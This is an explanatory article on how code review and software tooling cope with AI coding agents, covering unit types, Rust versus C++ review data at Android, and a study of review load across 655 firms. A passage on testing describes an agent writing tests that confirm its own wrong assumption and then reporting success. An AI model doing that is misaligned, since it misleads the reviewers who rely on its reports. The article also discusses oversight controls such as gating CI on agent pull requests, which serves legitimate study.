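# Redesigning software infrastructure so AI-written code is easier to oversee

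## How software is written, checked and approved

Most software work consists of changing existing programs. On a typical team, one person proposes a change, automated tools test it, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. Coding agents are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run programs and submit changes with little human help. They have strained this process because they can produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. The infrastructure around the code includes programming languages, the package managers that fetch outside code, automated tests and review tools. Engineers designed nearly all of it for human authors. Researchers and companies now disagree about whether to redesign it so that a person can tell what AI-written code does, where it came from and whether to accept it.

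### The path of one change

Suppose an app uploads files to a server and the uploads sometimes fail. A product manager asks for the app to wait 30 seconds after a failure and then try again. Her request is a specification, a statement of what a program must do, separate from the code that does it. It is a loose specification because it sets no limit on the number of attempts.

An engineer passes the request to a coding agent. The agent reads the upload code and writes a short function in TypeScript, a language that adds extra rules to JavaScript, the language of web browsers:

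```ts
function retryUpload(upload: () => void, waitSeconds: number): void {
  setTimeout(upload, waitSeconds);
}
```

To handle failed uploads, the agent adds the call `retryUpload(sendFile, 30)`. The function takes an action and a number of seconds, `waitSeconds`, and passes both to `setTimeout`, the browser's built-in timer. But `setTimeout` expects milliseconds, according to MDN's *Window* reference, a standard manual for browser programmers. The app will therefore wait 30 milliseconds instead of 30 seconds before retrying, and will send the server a rapid stream of retries while it is down. The correct line multiplies `waitSeconds` by 1,000.

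The first check comes from a compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, or from a separate type checker. Either one applies a type system, a set of rules about what kinds of value each part of a program may hold. Here the timer requires a number and `waitSeconds` is a number, so the checker accepts the function. It would have rejected `retryUpload(sendFile, "30 seconds")`, because a piece of text is not a number. Plain JavaScript has no such check, and the browser silently converts the text to a number. In MDN's example, the text "1 second" becomes zero and the timer fires without delay.

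A checker can catch the unit error only if the author can express the unit in the types. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (Marron, 2026) compares two declarations of a timer, `wait(duration: Int)` and `wait(duration: MilliSeconds)`. They are almost the same length, but with the first, a programmer or an agent has to guess the unit or look it up. If seconds and milliseconds are separate types, the checker can also reject one where the other is required, so the faulty function does not compile. Somebody still has to attach a unit to the bare number 30, and the checker will accept the code if they attach the wrong one. But a reader can now see the unit and check it in one place.

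A stricter language is one whose compiler or checker rejects more kinds of faulty program before they run. The kind of strictness governments have pressed for hardest is memory safety, the guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it has no right to use. Attackers exploit programs that lack it, for instance by making a program write past the end of the space it has reserved. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive remedy for such flaws. Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of error. The retry function is written in TypeScript, which is already memory safe, so it cannot corrupt memory, but it still waits the wrong length of time.

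Strict languages usually have an escape hatch, a construct that switches off some of the checks. In TypeScript, an author can give a value the type `any`, and the checker then accepts it almost anywhere. If the agent had declared `waitSeconds: any`, the text "30 seconds" would have passed. Rust, a memory-safe language for low-level programming, has a narrower escape hatch, the keyword `unsafe`. According to The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust*, it permits five additional actions, such as following a raw memory address, and leaves the other safety checks running. Programmers need escape hatches like these to talk directly to hardware or an operating system. The `unsafe` keyword also helps reviewers, because they can search for it.

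Copilot, the agent of the code-hosting company GitHub, can run tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code) in its own temporary environment before it hands anything over. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for approval before anyone merges it. On most projects, a pull request sets off the continuous integration (CI) pipeline, the automated builds, tests and checks that run on every proposed change. But according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the pipeline by default doesn't run on the agent's pull requests until a person has looked at the changes and clicked a button. GitHub requires this because the pipeline may have access to passwords and other secrets, and the agent's changes may include edits to the pipeline itself.

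A test that makes an upload fail and checks only for a second attempt will pass despite the unit error, but a test that uses a simulated clock to check that nothing happens for the first 29 seconds will fail and expose it. However, the agent often writes the tests as well. If it wrongly assumed that the timer counts in seconds, it may advance the simulated clock by 30 units, find the retry it expected and report success, even though the code does not do what was requested. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of computing researchers, warns of the same problem on a larger scale. It says agents can write test suites that increase coverage, the usual measure of how much code the tests exercise, while confirming incorrect behaviour.

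Code review follows the automated checks: someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it is merged. At Google, according to its engineers' published account, the author uploads the change with a description, and a review tool shows how it differs from the existing code. Reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". On GitHub, when Copilot writes the change and the project requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the change does not count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve it.

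Then someone merges the change and the team builds a release, which also includes outside code. For example, the agent might have imported a retry package instead of writing a function. A package is a unit of software that its producer distributes for others to use. A package manager fetches it from a registry, a service that matches the package's name to a particular file. A reviewer may see little more than a name and a version number in the pull request, even though the package adds a lot of code that nobody on the team has read.

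The team can ask for provenance, a record of who or what produced a piece of software, from which source and by which process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, sets out how a build service should generate and sign this record so that users can confirm that a package came from its stated source code. According to the SLSA documentation, provenance is not evidence that the code is good, and a package's rating does not cover the packages it depends on. A retry package with a perfect provenance record could contain the same confusion of seconds and milliseconds.

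### What the reviewer has to settle

A reviewer of a pull request must answer several questions. Google splits them among three approvals, though one person often gives all three. A fellow engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone with certified experience in the language approves its style. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* likewise has reviewers check the description and design before the quality of the code. For code written by an agent, a slightly different division is more useful: whether the code is free of mechanical errors, whether it does what somebody asked for, whether it fits the system, and who is responsible for it.

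Machines are best at catching mechanical errors, such as misspelled names, values of the wrong kind and illegal uses of memory. According to Google's account, automated tests and static analysis, which examines code without running it, reduce the need for people to check correctness. But a tool catches only the errors that its rules describe, and those rules differ from language to language. For example, a reader has to catch unit errors in code that uses ordinary TypeScript numbers, while the checker catches most of them in code that uses unit types. Much of the case for stricter languages is that they let tools catch errors that people would otherwise have to find.

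It is harder to check whether the code does what somebody asked, because a machine can compare code only with a precise specification. "Wait 30 seconds and try again" is too vague. If the requirement is "No second attempt begins less than 30,000 milliseconds after a failure", a team could test it or even attempt formal verification, a machine-checked proof that code meets its specification. The proof would not show whether 30 seconds was a sensible wait. Burns and colleagues describe this distinction as two questions engineers ask, whether they built the system right and whether they built the right system. They expect effort to shift toward the second question as code becomes easier to produce, and they regard ordinary language as an imperfect way to convey what a user wants.

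Whether a change fits the existing code is partly a matter of rules and partly of judgement. For example, an agent may write a second retry function when the app already has one. Google's code owners ask whether a change will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to look after it. A team can automate some of these checks. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built entirely with Codex, the company's coding agent. The application has fixed layers, and custom linters block any code that depends on a layer it should not touch, so reviewers do not have to look for that fault. But a person had to decide on the layers, and a linter cannot detect a bad design that follows its rules.

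Somebody also has to answer for the change. If the retries bring down the server at night, that person has to explain the code and repair it, and no test can establish in advance that anyone will. Software can make sure that a name is attached to the change. SLSA's *Source* requirements, for example, distinguish a "trusted person", whom an organisation authorises to propose and approve changes, from a "trusted robot", which it authorises to act only in defined contexts. But a name gives little assurance if that person never read the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers have always relied on what they know about an author, such as past work, familiarity with that part of the system and readiness to reply. Those cues mean less when an agent wrote the change, and the reviewer has to find out who, if anyone, can back up the claims that come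 with it.

### Review load

The total human effort that a team spends on review is its review load:

*review load = number of changes × effort per change*

A hypothetical team that reviews 40 pull requests a week at half an hour each spends 20 hours on review. If agents raise the number to 120 and nothing else changes, review takes 60 hours. Queues of unread changes have grown at many companies. The team can get back to 20 hours by cutting review to ten minutes per change, or by letting 80 of the 120 through without human review. It can also combine the two, with people reviewing 60 changes at 20 minutes each.

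Each change takes less effort to review when the reviewer has fewer things to check. A unit type removes one check, and memory safety removes a whole class of them. The author's presentation of the change also matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness from reviewability, which is whether a pull request comes with enough context, evidence, limits on its scope and human engagement for a reviewer's time to be well spent. Even an unfinished change can be easy to review if its description gives the purpose and the known gaps, such as having no limit on the number of retries yet. Without an explanation, even a correct change can be hard to review, because the reviewer has to spend the time the author saved reconstructing it.

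A team can reduce the number of changes that need a person's approval by accepting some on other grounds, such as approval by an AI reviewer. Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count its AI reviewer's approval toward the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths, so a team might let the AI approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to payment code.

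The two factors are not independent, so savings are easy to overstate. If simple changes skip human review, the remaining ones are harder than average and each takes longer to review. Review hours can also fall because developers review less carefully. Boonstra (2026), writing about a team at Google in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes "approval fatigue", in which developers who face a constant stream of small requests start to click "Approve" by reflex. This reduces both the hours spent on review and the value of the review.

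### Three answers

One answer is to rebuild the tools for AI authors. Marron argues that existing languages are full of implicit behaviour and special cases, which an agent may guess wrongly and a reviewer has to keep in mind, and that a language where the program text states intent should help both. Burns and colleagues say current languages suit human readers but push AI models into costly trial and error, and they call for new languages built for agents. But models have learned from existing code. Lopopolo found that so-called "boring" technologies tend to be easier for agents, partly because the training data contains so much of them. A new language lacks this advantage, and moving existing code to it costs money before it saves reviewers any time.

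A more cautious approach is to keep the languages and change the tools and review process around them. Boonstra's team added linters and compulsory AI-written tests, attached an AI-generated guide to every pull request with its likely points of failure, and let reviewers approve a change on condition that its tests pass. None of this requires rewriting programs. But `setTimeout` stays the same, so anyone reading the code still has to know that its delay is in milliseconds, or rely on finding that in the guide.

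The last answer is to leave more of the checking to AI. On Lopopolo's team, people may review pull requests but do not have to. Agents review one another's work and often merge their own changes. This reduces the number of changes that need human review more than any new language could. But it depends on the reviewing agent catching what the writing agent missed, and two copies of one model may well make the same mistake about a timer. For that reason, Burns and colleagues suggest using different models to write code and to attack it. Lopopolo cautions that the approach relies heavily on the structure of that one codebase, and that nobody yet knows how well such a system holds up over years. The team kept mechanical checks when its people stopped reading every change. It imposed strict layers and automatic rules much earlier than is normal for a young product, because it believed these let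 agents work quickly without the design decaying.

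## What AI coding agents did to code review at 655 companies

Companies that adopted coding agents opened more pull requests, and each pull request took longer to get through review. Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured both effects, which together determine review load, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They also found that finished work grew far less than the amount of code.

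The economists' records come from Jellyfish, a firm that sells an analytics platform to engineering managers. The platform combines staff lists, calendars, coding activity on services such as GitHub, tickets from task trackers such as Jira, and the use of three AI tools: GitHub Copilot, the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for proprietary information but did not review its science. The paper's first version appeared in January 2026. The revised version of November 14 covers 445 million work events, such as code submissions, ticket updates and meetings, from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Woodruff (2026) described the paper's results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, published in his newsletter on software.

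### Comparing companies before and after

Suppose one company adopts an agent in March and another in September. From March to September, the late adopter shows what was happening without the agent. If pull requests rise by 40% at the early adopter and by 5% at the late one, the estimated effect of the agent is the difference, 35 percentage points. Chen and Stratton pooled such comparisons across the companies they studied, a method economists call staggered difference-in-differences.

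The method works only if early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without the agent. The economists argue that they would, because the time companies take over security checks, legal approval and pilot trials varies widely, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing. This argument is reasonable for growth but weaker for code review, because a company nervous about AI-written code may tighten its approval rules in the month it buys the agent. The method would then count the effect of the new rules as an effect of the agent.

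Adoption is also an imprecise measure of AI use. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Some engineers will have used AI on private accounts before that day, and others will have ignored the licence after it. Both reduce the measured difference between before and after, so the estimates probably understate an agent's effect on someone who uses it.

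The main results changed noticeably between the August and November versions of the paper:

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise | +13.7% (borderline) |

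An issue in Jira is a ticket for a task or a fault. The economists count closed issues as finished output because an issue closes once the work is running in the live product. In August they could rule out a rise of more than 12% in closed issues, but their November estimate is a rise of 13.7%. The change could come from the five extra months of data, a period when agents were improving quickly, or from the somewhat different set of firms. The economists call the new figure borderline, so the true effect could still be close to zero. They also checked whether teams had started writing bigger tickets, which would make the count understate output. For the August version, they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average.

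### Where the extra code went

According to Woodruff, pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval. They waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and active review took 58.5% longer. The total grew by less than either part, presumably because these are separate estimates. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments per change. The August version has the same pattern, and in it a larger share of changes needed revision before approval.

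Longer waits alone don't explain the missing output, because a change that takes three days to approve instead of two still arrives. Output falls behind if the backlog keeps growing or if each finished task takes more attempts. The November figures at least partly fit the second explanation. Firms opened 35.7% more pull requests but resolved only 13.7% more issues, which works out to about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue. Woodruff interprets the gap as reviewers catching faults and sending the work back. Chen and Stratton include a similar idea in their model, where AI changes both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers.

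Other things could widen the gap too. Jellyfish wrote about a preliminary version of the paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. It suggested that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or cleaning up old code, and that cautious companies may use AI for minor bugs instead of new features. It also said that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster, the opposite of the later finding. This difference may be due to the tools, because when the preliminary work came out, most firms had more experience with AI assistants, which suggest code to a developer, than with agents. The August version attributes the review bottleneck specifically to agents.

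By Woodruff's account, the economists estimate that review labour rose 43.4% and coding labour fell 22.7%. The rise in review labour is much smaller than the increase in pull requests and review time would suggest. There were 1.357 times as many pull requests, each with 1.585 times the active review time, which multiplies to about 2.15 times as many hours. But a review can be open for a day while the reviewer does other work or waits for the author to fix something. If the figures share a base, 43.4% more labour spread over 35.7% more pull requests is only about 6% more labour on each.

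The shift is still large. On a hypothetical team that spent 66 hours a week writing code and 34 reviewing it, the same percentages would result in 51 hours of writing and 49 of reviewing. The August version found no significant change in employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. The estimate for engineers alone was much less precise. As far as the data show, companies mostly moved existing staff from writing code to checking it.

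### Why hiring does not clear the queue

In the November data, reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff says the share would be 17.2% if companies picked reviewers at random. But the two numbers add up to 100%, so the 17.2% may instead be the share of reviews done by people who were new to the code. In that case there would be no random baseline to compare with the 82.8%, and some of it could come from small teams where everyone knows the code.

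Even so, the figure helps explain why a company can't quickly shorten its review queue by hiring. A new engineer with an agent can produce code in her first week. If she reviews a retry function for failed uploads, she can check its logic, but she won't know that the app already has one, or that the server went down last year when too many clients retried at once. New hires don't add review capacity until they understand the existing code. They learn it partly by asking current reviewers questions, so hiring may lengthen the queue at first.

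One weakness in this argument is that the 82.8% figure reflects who reviews changes now, not who could review them. Many companies have rules that send changes to familiar reviewers, as Google does by requiring an owner's approval. A company could relax its rule and measure how many faults less familiar reviewers miss.

A redesign could also try to make reviewers' familiarity with the code matter less. Unit types such as `MilliSeconds` do this for one kind of fault, mixed-up units, but a new reviewer can't learn about last year's outage from a type. How much of reviewers' knowledge can move into the code, tests or written specification varies greatly with the kind of fault.

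### From commits to releases

The same gap is wider among individual developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public activity with internal records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, that show when each person first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, rather than with a current non-adopter, because many apparent non-adopters use AI privately. As a placebo test, they ran the same procedure on coding tools without AI.

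AI coding tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Synchronous agents edit files while the developer watches, and asynchronous agents work on a task unattended, then submit a pull request. Developers using all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but published only 30% more releases.

News reports often quote 741% and 20% instead. Those numbers come from the same version of the paper, dated May 2026, and measure something else:

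| Increase | What rose | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 741% | Lines of code | Synchronous agents |
| 65% | Pull requests | Synchronous agents |
| 20% | Releases | Synchronous agents |
| 180% | Commits | All three generations together |
| 50% | Projects worked on | All three generations together |
| 30% | Releases | All three generations together |

IT Brew ties the first three figures to synchronous agents, as the paper does, but Quartz (2026) is less precise. It describes a 40% rise in commits from autocomplete as a rise in code submitted for review, although developers can make commits without submitting them. The unit matters because lines of code are the easiest to inflate. With all three generations of tools, lines rose to 17.3 times their earlier level and pull requests to 2.5 times.

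That rise in pull requests is far bigger than the 35.7% at the Jellyfish firms. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started to use the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over whole companies, including engineers who hardly used them. The GitHub study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which is where the Jellyfish data are most useful. In both studies, the increase is smaller for measures closer to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months has not.

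### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues treat software development as a series of stages. Lines of code go into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without matching extra effort, while above 1, plenty of code could make up for a shortage of effort.

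The usual constant-elasticity formula shows what follows. With every quantity written as a multiple of its level before AI:

*output = [θ × code^ρ + (1 − θ) × effort^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of code relative to effort. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3, and equal weights make θ equal to 0.5. If an agent produces ten times the code while human effort stays at 1, the code term is 10 to the power −3, or 0.001, and the average of 0.001 and 1 is 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.26, so ten times the code yields about 26% more output.

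Most of that gain comes early. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%, because the code term shrinks to zero and output then depends only on the effort term. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the code would instead give 3.2 times the output. The gain also shrinks with each further stage, falling from 26% to about 10% after a second stage with the same weights and unchanged effort.

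If the amount of code stays at ten times its original level and human effort doubles, output rises to 2.5 times its original level. In the model, a tool that lets a reviewer get through twice as much in an hour has the same effect as a second hour of her time. Another term sets how much of the work an agent does by itself can be cleared by one unit of review time. If a reviewer can clear four pull requests an hour and has five hours, 20 of an agent's 60 pull requests become usable and the other 40 add nothing. A language or review tool that made AI-written code quicker to check would raise that hourly rate and, with these numbers, would be far more useful than a faster agent.

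The equal weights are only illustrative, and the model makes important simplifications. It holds human effort fixed, whereas the Jellyfish firms moved labour into review. It also assumes that AI output is worthless until a person reviews it, unless the AI needs no review at all. The OpenAI team Lopopolo described, which lets agents merge one another's changes, falls between these two cases.

In the November version, Chen and Stratton used their own model to project software output five years ahead. If review continues at its current pace, Woodruff reports, output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or just under 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year. Both figures extend recent trends through a simplified model, so they are more useful for estimating how much output slow review might hold back than as forecasts.

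Woodruff worries about what executives will do with the larger number. A company can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make a change easier to understand. It can also let more changes through automatically and set merge-time targets for managers. Approval times fall either way, so a dashboard that tracks only those times won't show which approach the company took.

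### Has review become a rubber stamp?

Two days before his article on the Harvard paper, Woodruff had published a more pessimistic essay. He wrote that when output triples, review "either becomes the whole job or becomes a ...", and he thought the latter happened on most teams. He added that teams using AI shipped more and that what they shipped broke more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the November version.

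The data suggest that reviewers still read the changes they approve. Longer approval times alone would not show this, since a reviewer can leave a change in the queue for three days and then approve it without reading it. But comments per change also rose by 38.6%, and reviewers sent more changes back, which they would not do if they were approving by reflex. AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms have adopted, could in principle produce such comments, but people still do most of the reviewing and commenting. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted coding agents, and the estimate was slightly negative. If reviewers had been approving a third more pull requests without reading them, users and testers would probably have noticed.

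These are averages, though, and they can rise even if a team argues for days over changes to its payment system and approves everything else in seconds. The rough estimate of 6% more labour per pull request also suggests less extra reading than the jump in review times does. A new rule can also slow approvals without making anyone read more carefully. One of the 21 engineers whom the economists interviewed said that AI-generated commits had caused outages, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens the queue for senior engineers regardless of how well they review.

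The lack of outage records is a more serious gap. A Jira bug report can describe anything from a misaligned button to lost customer data, and a company might have two disastrous outages in a year without visibly changing its total number of reports. Some faults also take months to surface, and the data end in August 2026. The flat number of bug reports is therefore decent evidence that everyday quality held up, but weak evidence about rare, expensive failures.

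The sample probably also makes the typical company look better than it is. Firms that pay for engineering analytics have managers who watch how long review takes, and Woodruff suspects they are more disciplined than most. Evidence from elsewhere looks worse. According to Votazz (2026), a blog that summarises research based on public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, 61% of pull requests from AI agents received no review before someone merged or closed them. That figure includes pull requests that people closed without using, and a developer working alone may read an agent's code closely without leaving a formal review. It therefore cannot show that most companies rubber-stamp AI-written code, though the Jellyfish data cannot rule this out for companies without analytics. To settle the question, researchers would need outage records from companies with and without analytics, linked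 to the pull requests that caused the outages and to what the reviewers did with them.

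## Rust in Android and the time spent on review

The Jellyfish results average over every programming language a company uses, so they cannot show whether a stricter language makes review quicker. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares C++ and Rust, the two languages developers use to write low-level code for Android, Google's phone operating system. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers had to withdraw far fewer of them afterwards.

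### What the Rust compiler rejects

C++ leaves it to the programmer to make sure that memory is still valid when the program uses it. This program compiles in C++:

```cpp
#include <iostream>
#include <vector>

int main() {
  std::vector<int> waits = {30, 60};
  int& first = waits[0];
  waits.push_back(120);
  std::cout << first;
}
```

A vector is a list that can grow. It keeps its items side by side in one block of memory, and when the block is full, `push_back` copies everything to a larger block and frees the old one. The variable `first` still refers to the old block. The last line may print 30, print nonsense or crash the program, depending on what has happened to that memory since.

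The same program in Rust does not compile:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut waits = vec![30, 60];
    let first = &waits[0];
    waits.push(120);
    println!("{first}");
}
```

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when it leaves the block of code that contains the owner. If a programmer hands a list to a new owner, the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Code can also borrow a value without owning it. Rust allows many readers or a single writer, but never both, and no borrow may outlast the value. Here `first` borrows from `waits` until the last line, and `push` has to write to `waits` before then, so the compiler reports an error. Printing the number before adding to the list would fix the error.

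These rules also prevent data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. Data races are hard to find by testing because they depend on timing. In Rust, threads that change shared data must use a lock or a similar mechanism, and the compiler rejects ordinary code that does not.

Other faults depend on values that exist only while the program runs. If a program tries to access the tenth item in a list of three, the compiler usually cannot detect the mistake in advance. The compiler therefore adds a check that stops the program before it can read or overwrite neighbouring memory.

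A reviewer has less code to read when a change is written in Rust. If a C++ change adds a call to `push_back`, she has to consider whether anything else still refers to the vector's old memory, which may mean reading a file that the change doesn't touch. The Rust compiler rules out such references before she opens the change. She still has to judge whether 30 seconds is a sensible wait and notice if someone has added a second retry function, because the compiler checks for neither.

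### What "unsafe" permits

The compiler also rejects some correct programs, because it cannot prove that they are safe, and an operating system needs many of them. Inside an `unsafe` block, Rust's escape hatch, a programmer can also:

- follow a raw memory address
- call a function marked `unsafe`, which includes most functions written in C
- use a global variable that other code can change
- implement an interface whose safety the compiler cannot check
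- read from a union, a piece of memory that may hold any one of several types

The compiler does not check that these five actions are safe, so the author is responsible for doing so, and many projects expect a comment explaining why the code is safe.

Such a comment can be wrong, as one was in the Rust version of Android's Binder driver, which passes messages between programs. An `unsafe` line in the driver removed an item from a linked list, where each item stores the addresses of its neighbours. According to *CVE-2025-68260 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the comment above the line stated that the item was either in this list or in no list. But another function took a lock, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock and then worked through them. If a second thread ran the `unsafe` line during that last step, both threads could change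 the same addresses at once, which corrupted memory and caused a crash.

The keyword helped a reviewer by marking the dangerous line, and the comment gave her a precise claim to check. But to find the error, she would have had to read the other function and notice that the items were briefly in neither place the comment allowed for.

### How Google compared Rust with C++

Vander Stoep counted only changes that Android's platform developers made to Google's own code. Most of these developers are Google engineers, and many write both Rust and C++. He compared changes of similar size, using the size classes in Gerrit, the review tool. Rust code does slightly more per line than C++, so a Rust change of equal length contains a little more to review. There was enough code to compare because developers added about as much Rust as C++ in 2024, net of deletions, and slightly more Rust than C++ in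 the first three quarters of 2025.

Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions (new versions that an author uploads during review) than C++ changes, and this gap has held since 2023. The 25% saving in review time was less consistent. Rust changes of most sizes took a similar time or slightly less, but large C++ changes took noticeably longer than large Rust ones in 2024 and 2025.

Fewer revisions could explain most of the time saved. If review time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round, 20% fewer rounds cut the total by 20%. Each round then has to be only about 6% shorter for the total to fall by 25%, because 0.80 × 0.94 is roughly 0.75. This rough calculation from averages suggests that reviewers sent Rust changes back less often but did not read them much faster.

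The largest difference was in rollbacks, which are emergency withdrawals of changes that turn out after review to contain unexpected faults. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate for Rust was about four times lower than for C++. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) had put the Rust rate at less than half that of C++, without limiting the figure to medium and large changes. The rollback data also make it less likely that reviewers approved Rust changes without checking them carefully, because more faults should then have reached the shared code and forced developers to roll back more changes.

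Rollbacks also add to review load, because somebody has to review the corrected change. The amount depends on how common rollbacks are, and Google gives only the ratio between the C++ and Rust rates. If developers rolled back 4% of C++ changes and 1% of Rust changes, every hundred changes would require four extra reviews in C++ and one in Rust. Rust would then save little reviewing, although it may prevent a good deal of disruption for other teams.

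The 25% reduction would help a team with coding agents, but not enough to clear its backlog. In the hypothetical team, agents raised review work from 20 hours a week to 60. If the whole 25% reflected less effort by reviewers, the work would fall to 45 hours. To get back to 20, the team would still have to cut another 25 hours through smaller changes, better tools or fewer human reviews.

### What else could explain the difference

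Android's changes were not randomly assigned to languages. Google's policy is to use memory-safe languages for new code and leave most old code alone, so much of the Rust work is probably in new components, while C++ developers also maintain old ones. A change to a ten-year-old component may take longer to review in any language, because the reviewer has to understand what other code relies on it. A fault in a new component may also affect fewer people, which makes an emergency rollback less likely. Comparing changes of similar size does not correct for either of these differences.

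The "considerable overlap" between the Rust and C++ developers makes it less likely that Rust looks good only because better engineers use it. But the overlap doesn't show how each developer's Rust changes compare with their own C++ changes, and engineers may choose Rust for the tasks that suit it best.

As Rust spread over the three years, the gap in revisions persisted and the Rust rollback rate kept falling. Review times also moved further in Rust's favour between 2023 and 2024. If the early results had come from a few enthusiasts working on easy first projects, Rust's advantage should have shrunk. Vander Stoep suggests that the team's growing expertise explains the change in review times. If he is right, a company that adopts Rust should not expect the full saving in review time in its first year.

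These measurements are consistent with an earlier survey from 2022, in which Google engineers reported that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct. But these were impressions, and people who had made the effort to learn Rust may have been inclined to like it.

Time in review is also a poor measure of effort, because it includes waiting. If Rust reviewers have shorter queues, Rust changes will be approved sooner even if they take just as much work to review. The number of revisions is a better guide, because each new version normally gives the reviewer more to read. The 20% drop in revisions is therefore probably closer to the real reduction in effort than the 25% drop in review time, although neither figure measures reading time.

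C++ is also easy to improve on in this respect. Vander Stoep left Java and Kotlin, Android's other main languages, out of the comparison because they do different jobs in the system. Both are already memory safe, as are Python and TypeScript in ordinary use. A company whose agents write Python would still benefit from features of Rust such as stricter types and protection against data races, but its reviewers do not spend their time looking for code that uses freed memory. The Android figures do not measure what such a company would save.

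Google also doesn't say how many of the changes AI wrote. Some developers were using AI on Android's Rust code by 2026. GCVE, another vulnerability database, reproduces a note on a later Binder bug. The note's author reports that Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, found the cause at the first attempt. The compiler applies the same rules to code written by people and by AI, and an agent can read its error messages and correct the code before a person sees it. The saving in review time could be larger for agents' code, because agents make those corrections easily. It could also be smaller if agents write `unsafe` blocks with convincing but false comments, which take a reviewer longer to check than a missing comment would.

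Google could settle much of this by comparing the same developers' Rust and C++ changes to components that began in the same year, and by separating changes written by agents from the rest. It presumably has the records to do so. Rust probably reduces rework during review compared with C++, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### One near miss in five million lines

The evidence on security is much stronger. Android contained roughly 5 million lines of Rust in November 2025, and its developers had found one potential memory safety vulnerability in them:

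*1 vulnerability ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines*

Google's historical figure for its C and C++ code is about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, which is 5,000 times the figure of 0.2 for Rust. Vander Stoep claims only a reduction of more than 1,000 times, and this caution is sensible because the Rust figure is based on a single vulnerability. A standard 95% interval for a count of one runs up to about 5.6, which would mean 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines and a ratio of about 900.

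Most of the Rust code is also new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If they had found only one in ten, the true density would be 2 flaws per million lines, still 500 times lower than in C and C++.

The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads images in the AVIF format. Attackers target image readers because a phone may open a picture without its owner doing anything. OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, attributes the flaw to an incorrect bounds check, the test that a position lies within the allotted memory. In ordinary Rust, the automatic check would have stopped the program, but this was `unsafe` code, where the programmer had to get the check right, so the program could write past the end of that memory. OSV rates the flaw critical because, combined with other bugs, it could let an attacker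 run code on the phone remotely.

Android's memory allocator, Scudo, caught the error. Scudo assigns blocks of memory to programs and places inaccessible areas called guard pages around large blocks. A program that tries to access a guard page crashes immediately. According to Vander Stoep, this made the flaw impossible to exploit on devices with Scudo, and the crashes helped developers find it. Finding it took longer than it should have because the crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause. Google has since corrected the reports and begun preparing a course on `unsafe` Rust for its developers. The fix, Android's *[25Q2-release] crabbyavif fixes for NV12 crashes*, changed three files.

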